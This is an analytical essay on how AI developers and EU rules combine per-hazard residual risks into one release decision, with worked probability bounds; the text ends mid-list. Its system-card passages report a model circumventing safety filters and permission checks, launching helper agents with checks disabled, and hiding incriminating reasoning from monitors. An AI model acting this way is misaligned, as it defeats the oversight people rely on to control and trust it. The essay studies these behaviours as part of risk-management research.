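# Combining the residual risks of separately argued hazards into one decision to deploy an AI model

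## Separate safety arguments and the single decision to release

Frontier AI models are general-purpose AI systems at or near the limit of current capability. Before releasing one, its developer examines several possible routes to catastrophe, including help with biological weapons, cyberattack, and loss of human control over the model. Each route gets its own tests, safeguards and verdict, but a single release exposes the public to all of them at once. Combining the residual risks means working out how much danger remains in total and comparing it with a limit on what is tolerable overall.

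### Basic terms

A hazard, which AI developers usually call a domain, is one source of possible catastrophe that has its own safety argument. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) makes the usual distinction between inherent risk, the level before any safeguards, and residual risk, the level that remains with safeguards in place. The decision to release a model depends on the residual risk. For example, a model that could teach a chemistry student to make nerve gas has a high inherent risk, but its residual risk may be small if filters stop nearly all such answers and nobody can steal the model's files.

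A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides it into four parts: the scope (which system, available to whom, with what protections), the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, and the evidence for those arguments. The system is treated as unsafe until the argument is convincing. Normally the developer writes the case, a separate reviewer examines it, and it then goes to the decision-maker, such as a board of directors or a regulator. British nuclear regulation formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

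A per-hazard threshold is the limit that a developer applies to one hazard on its own, while an overall tolerance is a limit on the risk from all hazards together. Buhl and colleagues give an example of an overall tolerance in their sketch of a safety case, in which the risk is unacceptable if the system has a probability of one in ten million or more per year of causing, by any route, an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The figure is only an illustration, and elsewhere the same paper uses "catastrophic risk" to mean something larger, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Combining the risks from several hazards requires one definition of catastrophe that applies to all of them.

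Ziosi and colleagues point out that most of the thresholds AI developers apply are levels of capability, which stand in for risk. Crossing one often triggers extra safeguards and does not by itself forbid release. A developer can therefore clear a hazard either because the model lacks the dangerous ability or because, despite the model having it, the developer judges that the safeguards are sufficient.

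### One model, several verdicts

In September 2026 the developer Anthropic released a single model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and carries filters against dangerous requests in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser filters, for vetted users. The verdicts in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, look like this when set side by side:

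| Hazard | Main evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Expert trials, virology tasks | Model treated as capable; with safeguards, risk "low, but still not negligible" |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Expert trials, a team exercise, biological design tasks | Capability threshold not crossed |
| Misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings | Behavioural audits, monitoring of use inside the company, tests of covert action | Risk "low", where it had been "very low" |
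| Automated AI research | Measures of research speed, comparison with human researchers | Capability threshold not crossed; risk low |
| Cyberattack | Tests of finding and exploiting software flaws, attempts to defeat the safeguards | Strongest cyber capabilities of any Anthropic release; no critical way around the safeguards found |
| Manipulation | A simulated influence campaign | Score in the range of a threshold, but result classed as inconclusive |

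The first practical reason for dividing the work this way is that different hazards require different expertise. For the weapons hazards, Anthropic had specialists in virology, biosecurity and chemical defence develop attack scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insight, comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. The model also scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers scores above 0.80 notable. These specialists would be of little help in judging whether a model hides its actions from the people overseeing it.

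The evidence about misalignment is different because the concern is what the model does when nobody has asked it for anything harmful. While monitoring internal use, Anthropic found the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks and, very occasionally, launching helper agents with those checks switched off. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish users' tasks and had no independent goal.

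Different hazards also need different safeguards. A filter that blocks outside users' questions about a pathogen does little to stop a model from misusing its own access inside the company that built it. That risk calls for monitoring the model and limiting what it can access.

Arguing each hazard separately isn't careless, but the verdicts are hard to combine because they describe different things. "Low, but still not negligible" describes a residual risk, "threshold not crossed" describes an ability, and "inconclusive" describes a test. Anthropic's executive summary lists the findings without a figure for the total risk, and these words alone don't seem enough to compute one.

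Another difficulty is that hazards can overlap, as a release by OpenAI two days later shows. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level of cyber capability, at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions both by people misusing the model and by the model acting against its developers' intentions. An attack that the model launched on its own initiative would belong under both cyberattack and loss of control, so anyone adding up the two hazards has to decide where to count it to avoid counting it twice.

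The findings on Astra were also mixed. In a simulation built from more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the model drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. But it was harder to monitor, because it was better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information there. OpenAI had to weigh the better behaviour against the reduced transparency within this one hazard before it could consider the result alongside the cyber risk.

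Outside readers face the same problem. Anthropic released the next version, Fable and Mythos 5.2, in November 2026. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) went through the company's verdicts one at a time. He agreed that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel biological weapons and tentatively agreed that misalignment risk was low, but disputed the verdict on automated research. Separate arguments make such a disagreement easy to locate, but they provide no rule for how it should affect the decision to release.

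Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, criticise the related habit of dividing an AI safety case by stage of development, for example into a separate "pretraining safety case". They argue that this gives up the method's main strength, which is judging the system as a whole. Their own worked example uses one argument to cover both weapons capabilities and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. The criticism applies only partly to division by hazard, because different experts will still have to examine different hazards, but someone needs to combine their findings into a judgement of the whole system.

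### The step that the cyber template leaves out

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), one of the earliest detailed templates for an AI safety case, marks where that should happen. It outlines an argument that a model is too weak at hacking to pose an unacceptable cyber risk, and a developer would fill in its own test results. The argument is a tree in which each claim rests on more specific claims, down to claims that evidence can support directly.

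Level 0 is the objective for the whole model. Level 1 splits it into a separate safety case for each domain: cyber; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and potentially others. Goemans and colleagues declare both levels out of scope and develop only the cyber branch. But they do state the assumption behind this split in a side-claim, C1.X, that the breakdown into domains is adequate. For this to hold, the developer must have identified all the major domains, and risks that are each acceptable on their own must not add up to an unacceptable overall level.

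The second part of the claim states the whole problem of combining risks, and the template offers little to support it. Goemans and colleagues expect developers to rely on assessments by third parties, including governments, or on standard hazard analyses. The two analyses they name are System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which looks for unsafe interactions between the parts of a system, and Failure Modes and Effect Analysis, which goes through the ways each part can fail. Both are good at finding hazards, so they are relevant to the first part of the claim, but neither is a method for adding up risks across domains.

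The same gap exists within a single hazard. Cyber risk, for example, consists of many scenarios, each pairing an attacker with a method and a target. A developer might show that every scenario is acceptable and conclude that cyber risk is acceptable, without adding up the risks of the scenarios. In a footnote to an example of this kind, Goemans and colleagues presume that the acceptable risks do not add up to an unacceptable one.

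The template also states its top-level objective in words. The stated reason is that a numerical limit would suggest more rigour than present methods have, because nobody can yet reliably convert test results into probabilities of harm. That is a fair reason, but without numbers one cannot check C1.X by arithmetic. The template takes the acceptable level of risk as an input, set after someone has weighed the model's benefits. Those benefits come from the release as a whole, which is another reason the final judgement cannot be made within any single domain.

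### What follows from passing every threshold

Suppose a model has *n* hazards with residual risks *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, and its developer has shown that each *r*ᵢ is below its own threshold *t*ᵢ. Let *R* be the total risk and *T* the overall tolerance. Does it follow that *R* is below *T*?

The conclusion does not follow, because *T* does not appear in any of the premises. It needs a further premise that relates the thresholds to the tolerance and specifies how the risks combine. In an invented example, used from here on, a model has a yearly risk of catastrophe of 0.08% through biological weapons, 0.06% through cyberattack, 0.09% through loss of control and 0.05% through manipulation. The threshold for each hazard is 0.1% and the overall tolerance is 0.2%. Each risk is below its threshold, but the four add up to 0.28%, which exceeds the tolerance.

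The word "total" is itself ambiguous, and people who use it may have any of three quantities in mind.

One measure is the probability of at least one catastrophe in a given period. The sample limit of Buhl and colleagues and the percentages in the four-hazard example are both of this type. This measure needs only a cut-off for what counts as a catastrophe, and every event above the cut-off counts the same, whether it kills two thousand people or two million.

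Another quantity is the expected harm, the sum of each possible outcome's severity multiplied by its probability. Ziosi and colleagues give severity times likelihood as the usual basis for acceptance criteria in safety-critical industries. Expected harm accounts for how severe each outcome is, but it requires a common unit for all harms, and there is no agreed way to convert between deaths from a pathogen, money lost to cyberattacks and an erosion of public trust.

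The last is the probability of the very worst outcome, such as an event that kills more than a million people. It is one of several measures of the extreme end of the range of consequences. Ziosi and colleagues list two others, both from finance, among the standard options. Value at risk is the loss that only a stated small share of outcomes exceeds, and conditional value at risk is the average loss within that worst share.

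The choice between them can reverse a ranking. Take three invented models, each with a single way to go wrong:

| Model | Yearly probability | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths per year | Yearly probability of more than a million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 2,000 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 0.02% | 500,000 | 100 | 0 |
| C | 0.001% | 5,000,000 | 50 | 0.001% |

With the cut-off for a catastrophe at 1,000 deaths, Model A is the most dangerous by the probability of at least one catastrophe, Model B by expected harm, and Model C by the probability of the worst outcome. A developer that says its total risk is low therefore tells the public little unless it names the quantity it means. A single document can also use more than one quantity. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims, in its argument about misalignment, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low and that safeguards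 will probably prevent catastrophic harm from certain kinds of misalignment. Both claims may be true, but they concern different quantities, so one can't be substituted for the other when risks are added up.

### Overall risk acceptance as an open problem

Other industries have methods for combining risks. In an April 2026 survey, Ziosi and colleagues list several, from a weighted sum of all the risks to models of how one risk affects another. Another approach, the principle "globally at least equivalent", may allow an added risk if reductions elsewhere are at least as large.

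Ziosi and colleagues call overall risk acceptance for frontier AI "underdeveloped". Developers' safety frameworks concentrate on accepting or rejecting individual risks, and often omit or leave implicit how to combine those risks and what criteria to judge the result by. Little research has examined whether the older methods would work for frontier AI. The survey names several obstacles: the risks depend on one another, adding them up discards information, the same model serves very different uses, and some harms are much easier to quantify than others. It classes overall risk acceptance as a challenge to established risk management and assigns it to developers, researchers, domain specialists and standards bodies. In keeping with its purpose, the survey proposes no solution.

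They find it especially unclear whether a single unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. The cyber template implies that it should, because the top claim fails if any branch below it fails. The principle of global equivalence suggests otherwise, since a large enough improvement in one place could offset a worse risk in another. In the four-hazard example, no single risk is unacceptable but the total may be, so a rule that checks each hazard separately would not reject the model.

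## How AI developers and EU rules treat the overall risk now

Most large AI developers publish a frontier safety framework, a policy stating which hazards the company tests for, which findings trigger stronger safeguards, and who decides whether to release a model. If a company had a tolerance for overall risk, it would belong in this document. EU law adds requirements, and a voluntary code explains what they mean for the most capable models.

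### Four frameworks compared

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July and was still the latest version listed on the company's website in December (Anthropic, 2026). The table compares it with three frameworks from 2025: OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September) and Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (February).

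| Developer | Hazards with thresholds | Test for each hazard | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; misalignment in high-stakes settings; automated research | A strong argument that the model does not make catastrophe significantly more likely | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattack; AI self-improvement | Safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
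| Google DeepMind | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattack; manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment | An adequate safety case for each critical capability level reached | Internal governance body |
| Meta | Cyberattack; chemical and biological weapons | Whether the model would uniquely enable a listed attack scenario | Senior leadership |

Companies list different hazards. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattack or manipulation, although the company tests for both before a release. A total risk estimate based on one company's list would therefore leave out risks that another company counts.

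All four companies apply their tests to each hazard separately. One inadequate safety case is enough for Google DeepMind to hold back a model. The cyber template by Goemans and colleagues has the same rule.

OpenAI used to publish an overall rating equal to the highest of a model's category ratings. In 2024 it rated GPT-4o medium for persuasion and low in three other categories, so the overall rating was medium. Under this rule, a model with four medium ratings gets the same overall rating as a model with one medium and three low ratings. Applied to the four-hazard example, the rule gives 0.09%, the risk from loss of control, while the four risks add up to 0.28%.

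### The overall assessment in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic states its standards for individual hazards in words rather than numbers. For known chemical and biological weapons, it recommends that developers show that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" by using a model or stealing its files. For misalignment, it recommends showing that AI systems will not carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Because these standards apply to one hazard at a time, increases in risk that are each too small to count as significant could still add up to a significant one.

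These standards are also recommendations to the whole industry. Anthropic expects to meet some of them but does not guarantee that it will meet any. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that the first version of the policy was stricter. That version matched each level of capability with safeguards meant to keep catastrophic risk acceptable, and Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put them in place in time. The company dropped that approach in February 2026, arguing that a pause by one careful developer could leave the world less safe if others carried on with weak protections.

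Part of this reasoning concerns the total risk across companies, as when Anthropic writes that the overall level of catastrophic risk depends on several developers. On its website, Anthropic (2026) says that its Risk Reports, the periodic documents that the policy requires, quantify risk "across all our deployed models". A release decision also needs a total across hazards.

Anthropic's policy calls for an overall risk assessment but gives no method for it and no limit to compare it with. In a Risk Report, Anthropic must analyse the absolute risk that remains from each threat after safeguards, state whether the model has crossed the relevant threshold, and where relevant state whether the safeguards meet the recommended standard. The policy's next item reads, in full, "We will provide an overall risk assessment." Anthropic then makes a risk-benefit determination, in which it explains whether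 the benefits justify the identified risks.

Anthropic publishes its overall risk assessment in Risk Reports every three to six months, not with each release. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, its policy requires an analysis of that model's relevant risks but does not mention a new overall assessment. Anthropic can therefore release a model before it has to write an assessment of that model's total risk.

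Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether deployment can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Both bodies must approve the report if the decision relies heavily on marginal risk, meaning the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. The policy names the people who accept the residual risk, which many frameworks don't do, but it gives no method for combining the separate verdicts into a decision.

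### The Risk Reports of 2026

Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026. The section that judges all threats together, "Overall risk assessment and risk-benefit determination", takes up less than a page (p. 91). The discussion of the benefits of Anthropic's work just before it takes up about four pages.

The second report, from August, is 186 pages long and treats misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons separately. Like the first report, it contains an "Overall assessment of risk", but this one is in the misalignment section and covers only that threat.

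Within that section, Anthropic does combine risks. It lists eight pathways to catastrophe through misalignment, such as sabotage of safety research, tampering with the training data of later models, and a model copying itself to outside computers. It divides the expected harm into harm through these pathways, harm through any other pathway, and harm from misalignment that somebody engineered on purpose. These parts are designed to cover all the expected harm without overlapping, as they must if they are to be added together. For the eight pathways, Anthropic also considers how likely each kind of misalignment is, how much harm it could do, and how likely safeguards are to prevent it.

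The inputs, though, are words such as "low", "very low" and "somewhat likely". Three low risks may or may not add up to a low total, depending on where each one falls in the range of "low". The structure could be extended to weapons and cyberattack, but this problem would be worse because different teams may mean different things by "low".

The August report also shows that such words match the evidence only loosely. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic raised misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. It said that the change reflected uncertainty and that its own arguments probably still supported "very low". Anthropic had asked its model Claude to review the section, and Claude reported that senior people in the company had argued for both ratings.

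The verdict on chemical and biological weapons changed for another reason. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging, so Anthropic could find the flagged conversations later only by going back to the raw transcripts.

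Anthropic had another model search the transcripts, and that model marked 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams, and nearly all the others were deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and a sample of 30 tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic still changed its February verdict from "very low" to "low" and wrote that the discovery suggested "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

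That last remark has consequences beyond biology, because a company that overlooked a disabled safeguard for eleven months has some reason to be less sure of its other safeguards. When each threat gets a separate verdict, the correction appears under the hazard where the fault was found. An overall assessment would be the natural place to consider how far the correction should extend to other hazards.

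Anthropic also changed its threshold for novel weapons during 2026, from models that can "significantly help" the relevant attackers to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's models may give such attackers significant help without meeting the new definition. The new wording may describe the danger better, but it allows a model to stay below the threshold and still add substantially to the total risk.

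### METR's reviews and the hazards they left out

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, has done outside reviews of parts of these reports. In October 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the August verdict on misalignment. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and less because of safeguards or training in good behaviour. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

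The review was fairly brief and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed passages from it, but Jurkovic and colleagues state that the company removed nothing and that none of their conclusions changed.

When adding up risks, the reason for a rating matters as much as the rating, because a risk can be rated low due to either limited capabilities or strong safeguards. A low rating that depends on strong safeguards might hold for the next model, but one that depends on limited capabilities may not.

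The October review did not cover automated research or chemical and biological weapons. Two weeks later, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic had provided much more non-public information. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In its original review of the February report, METR (2026) had been more critical and did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated research was very low.

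The two autumn reviews, whose reviewers had different levels of access, cover two of the report's threats but not the weapons hazards. Anthropic's policy allows it to split a report among reviewers by expertise, provided that every section reaches at least one of them. The policy also lists the overall level of risk among the topics for outside commentary, but a reviewer who has seen only one section cannot judge the overall level.

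A full outside review is required only if a report covers models above the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request one, but had not done so when the August report came out, according to The Next Web.

### Risk tolerance in twelve frameworks

The missing overall limit seems to be part of a more general weakness. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian developer Cohere lowest, at 8%.

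A company that adopted the best practice found anywhere among the twelve would score 51%. The figure varies greatly between the four parts of the assessment:

| Part of the assessment | Median score | Score from combining the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% |

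Even the best practice in the AI industry is weak on risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting a risk tolerance, so a company wanting to improve has few good examples to copy. The industry already has much better examples in governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, but that analyzing AI risk may need methods that researchers are still developing.

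Under their standard, a tolerance is the maximum risk a company will accept, expressed as a probability and a severity of harm. The company should then turn it into pairs of measurable conditions. Each pair combines a sign of danger, such as a test score, with the strength of safeguards required once the model reaches that score. The company should use a risk model to explain why safeguards of that strength keep the residual risk within the tolerance. If it cannot achieve them, it should pause.

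All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining a tolerance. Many of their thresholds use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Stelling and colleagues also found phrases such as "may consider" attached to major steps like a pause, and it was often unclear who had the final say.

The scores measure only whether a commitment appears in a framework, not how good it is or whether the company keeps it, and scoring involves judgement. The study also predates Anthropic's rewritten policy, which includes a promise of an overall assessment. The finding on tolerance is still the most relevant one here, because without a stated tolerance there is nothing to compare the total risk with.

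### Each hazard and the whole in EU law

Article 9(5) of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to reduce risk until it can judge both the "residual risk associated with each hazard" and the "overall residual risk" of the system acceptable. Checking only the individual hazards is therefore not enough. The paragraph does not define "acceptable" or explain how to judge the overall risk. Rules for medical devices include a similar two-part requirement.

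The EU AI Act defines "high-risk" mainly by use. The category includes, for example, systems that select job applicants or assess creditworthiness, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. A frontier model does not fall under Article 9 merely because it is powerful. As adopted, the Act would apply Article 9 to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

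Frontier models come under a different part of the Act, which covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Article 55 requires their providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but does not repeat the double test of Article 9(5). That test does appear in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Companies can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, but Meta declined.

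Commitment 4 of the Code's safety and security chapter deals with accepting risk, and it works in several steps:

1. For each systemic risk it has identified, the company defines measurable tiers. The tiers must refer to the model's capabilities and may also include estimates of risk. At least one tier must lie above what the model has reached.
2. The company describes how it will use the tiers to decide whether "each identified systemic risk and the overall systemic risk are acceptable".
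3. It justifies why using the tiers in this way ensures that both are acceptable.
4. It applies the criteria to each risk with a safety margin that allows for uncertainty, and goes ahead with the model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

The Code requires companies to judge whether each risk and the total are acceptable. The criteria apply to individual risks, and the Code leaves the method for judging the total to the company, with no separate criterion for it and no formula for reaching one. The four risks that every signatory must consider are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. These closely match the hazards in the four-hazard example.

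The safety margin does not keep the total risk within tolerance either, because it allows for error in judging a single risk but not for the number of risks. If a company in that example reduced each threshold from 0.1% to 0.08%, four risks just under the new limit would still add up to almost 0.32%, against a tolerance of 0.2%.

Still, the third step improves on the cyber template, where it was only an assumption that acceptable risks do not add up to an unacceptable level. A signatory of the Code has to justify that claim for its own model. The effect of this requirement depends on what justification the EU's AI Office, which supervises these models, will accept. The Code's wording alone does not make clear whether it would be enough for a company to write that every risk is low and the total is therefore low.

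### The case for deciding hazard by hazard

Developers have a serious argument for using capability thresholds. A company can test whether a model helps a novice with a virology task or finds an unknown flaw in a program, but it can't observe the yearly probability that the model will contribute to a catastrophe, because such events are rare or have never happened. Thresholds base the decision on something experts can check, and they let a company prepare the matching safeguards in advance. A total risk figure built from guesses could also look more rigorous than it is, which is why Goemans and colleagues stated their top-level objective in words.

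Even assessing one hazard at a time is hard. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so it has built its industry recommendations around arguments for safety rather than fixed levels. On this view, it is too early to demand a figure for the total risk, because the earlier steps are not yet reliable.

One reply is that a company has a risk tolerance even if it refuses to state one. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company implicitly chooses how much risk to accept when it chooses its safeguards. If the tolerance is unstated, outsiders find it hard to examine that choice or to see whether the company accepts more risk the following year. A company therefore can't avoid the question of how much risk to accept by considering only capabilities. This doesn't show that good numbers are available, and attempts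 to build numerical models of AI risk are at an early stage.

Capability tests are also losing their advantage over risk estimates. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's clearest evaluations of automated research no longer register improvements. METR's doubt about whether the models had crossed the early-warning threshold also concerned automated research. Where tests can't distinguish one model from the next, a verdict on capability also depends on judgement, so it differs less from an estimate of risk.

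Anthropic's policy may provide the strongest reason to add the risks together, since it requires the company to weigh risks against benefits, and the benefits come from the release as a whole. Suppose a developer decides that the benefits of the model in the four-hazard example would justify a 0.2% yearly risk of catastrophe. If it compares those benefits with the 0.08% biological risk, and then separately with the risks of cyberattack, loss of control and manipulation, the release looks worthwhile each time. But the developer has then counted the same benefits four times, and they do not justify the combined risk of 0.28%.

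## Adding the hazards up

The 0.28% in the four-hazard example is the sum of 0.08%, 0.06%, 0.09% and 0.05%. This is the highest that the yearly probability of at least one catastrophe could be. The actual probability depends on how often catastrophes from different hazards would happen in the same year, which nobody can work out from the four figures alone.

### The range of possible totals

Imagine 10,000 equally likely versions of the coming year. A biological catastrophe happens in 8 of them, a cyber catastrophe in 6, a loss-of-control catastrophe in 9, and a manipulation catastrophe in 5. We want to know how many of the 10,000 contain at least one catastrophe.

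If no two catastrophes share a year, 8 + 6 + 9 + 5 = 28 years are bad, or 0.28%. This is the maximum, because there are only 28 catastrophes. The minimum is 9 bad years, or 0.09%, which happens if the biological, cyber and manipulation catastrophes all fall in the 9 years that have a loss-of-control catastrophe. There can't be fewer, because loss of control alone accounts for 9.

The same reasoning works for any number of hazards. If *R* is the probability of at least one catastrophe, then:

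largest single risk ≤ *R* ≤ *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ

The mathematician Maurice Fréchet proved in 1935 that these are the tightest possible limits when nothing is known about how the events are related, according to *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004). The upper limit, also known as the union bound, applies whether or not the events are independent (Devadas, 2026, *Useful Facts and Definitions*, a handout for a computer security course at MIT). Cryptographers routinely add up the probabilities of bad events to put an upper limit on the chance that any of them occurs.

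With independent hazards there is an exact answer. Two events are independent if the occurrence of one does not change the probability of the other. The probability of getting through the year without any catastrophe is then the product of the probabilities of avoiding each one, so:

*R* = 1 − (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂) … (1 − *r*ₙ)

In the four-hazard example this gives 1 − (0.9992 × 0.9994 × 0.9991 × 0.9995), or about 0.2797%.

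| How the catastrophes coincide | Yearly probability of at least one | Compared with the 0.2% tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| As often as possible | 0.09% | Below |
| Only by chance (independent) | 0.2797% | Above |
| Never | 0.28% | Above |

The total therefore exceeds the 0.2% tolerance unless the catastrophes often happen in the same year. They would have to overlap enough to reduce the number of years with a catastrophe from 28 to 20 in 10,000. If the hazards are independent, overlap reduces that number by only about 0.03. To claim that this model is within tolerance, a developer needs a specific reason to expect catastrophes to happen together, such as a single fault that disables several safeguards.

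When an analyst knows the direction of a dependence but not its strength, Ferson and colleagues give narrower limits for a pair of events. With a biological risk of 0.08% and a cyber risk of 0.06%, the probability of at least one catastrophe lies between 0.08% and 0.13995% if the two tend to happen together. If they tend to exclude each other, it lies between 0.13995% and 0.14%. The range is 0.08% to 0.14% when nothing is known about the dependence, so only learning that the dependence is negative narrows it much.

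### Why the sum is a good approximation

For two independent hazards, the exact total is *r*₁ + *r*₂ − *r*₁*r*₂. The last term corrects for years with both catastrophes, which the sum counts twice. This correction is tiny when both risks are small, such as about one year in two million for risks of 0.08% and 0.06%.

With more hazards there are more pairs to correct for, but the sum *S* of independent risks still exceeds the exact total by at most *S*²/2. At a sum of 10%, the error is therefore no more than half a percentage point. The approximation gets worse as the risks grow, as these totals for four equal and independent hazards show:

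| Risk from each hazard | Sum | Exact total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07% | 0.28% | 0.2797% |
| 2.5% | 10% | 9.6% |
| 10% | 40% | 34.4% |
| 30% | 120% | 76.0% |

Engineers have long used this shortcut, which they call the rare event approximation. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) explains how to trace a system failure back to the combinations of smaller faults that could cause it, then estimate its probability by adding up the probabilities of those combinations. NASA considers the sum typically accurate when the probabilities of the basic faults are below 0.1, and advises a more exact method if the sum itself is above 0.1. Collet (1996), in *Some remarks on rare-event approximation*, found that a common refinement of the sum makes it only negligibly more accurate when the faults have low probability.

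Many scenarios that are each negligible can add up to a large total. Some large fault trees have more than a million combinations of faults, and a million probabilities of one in a million add up to 1.

The choice between the sum and the exact formula for independent hazards hardly matters as long as the estimates are well below 10%. In the example, the two results differ by 0.0003 percentage points, far less than any plausible error in the four inputs.

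### What passing every threshold can guarantee

Suppose a developer applies the same threshold *t* to each of *n* hazards and the model passes all of them. Each risk is then at most *t*, so the total is at most *n* × *t*. If the developer knows nothing more, passing every threshold guarantees a total within the tolerance *T* only if:

*n* × *t* ≤ *T*

If *n* × *t* is larger than *T*, each of the *n* hazards can stay within its threshold *t* while the combined risk exceeds the tolerance *T*. This happens when the individual risks are close enough to the threshold and the catastrophes rarely or never coincide.

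The thresholds in the example allow a total of up to 4 × 0.1% = 0.4%, twice the tolerance. To guarantee that the total stays within the tolerance, the threshold for each hazard would have to be 0.05%, and the biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks all exceed that. Assuming the hazards are independent would raise the permissible threshold only to about 0.05004%. If the thresholds differ between hazards, their sum must not exceed *T*.

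A model can fail this condition and still be acceptable. Four risks of 0.04% would each pass a threshold of 0.1% and add up to 0.16%, which is within the tolerance. But the developer would have to add up the risks to know this, because the four passes would look the same as in the original example.

The condition also depends on the number of hazards. If a developer lists four hazards with a threshold of 0.05% each, then adds a fifth at the same threshold, the maximum total rises from 0.2% to 0.25% and the guarantee no longer holds. The fifth hazard may have existed all along, in which case the earlier guarantee covered only the hazards on the list. This matters in practice because companies' lists differ, as the comparison of frameworks showed.

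### Frequencies and probabilities

Nuclear engineers usually add frequencies. A frequency is the expected number of events per unit of time, so it can be greater than 1, unlike the probability of at least one event in that time. Severe storms on a coast might have a frequency of two a year, for example.

The IAEA's *Risk Aggregation for Nuclear Installations*, which the International Atomic Energy Agency published in 2021, gives the conversion between the two. If events happen at random with a constant frequency λ, the probability of at least one in a period *t* is:

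1 − e^(−λ*t*)

When λ*t* is below 0.1, the probability of a catastrophe is very close to λ*t*. In the four-hazard example, a frequency of 0.0028 catastrophes per year gives a yearly probability of 0.2796%. At 0.1 per year the probability is 9.5%, and at two per year it is 86%.

Frequencies are easier to add than probabilities because they need no correction for events in the same year. A year with two catastrophes adds two to the frequency count but counts only once toward the probability of at least one catastrophe.

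The IAEA derives the rules for adding nuclear risks from three assumptions:

- Events that arise over time, such as pipe breaks, have a constant frequency and no memory. Two "100-year floods" can come within a few years of each other, and the first does not make the second any less likely.
- Failures on demand, such as a valve that does not open when needed, behave like flips of a biased coin.
- Different accident scenarios are independent of each other. Events within one scenario may depend on each other, and the model of that scenario has to allow for this.

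Four properties follow:

1. The frequency of a scenario is the frequency of the event that starts it, multiplied by the probability of each later step given the steps before it.
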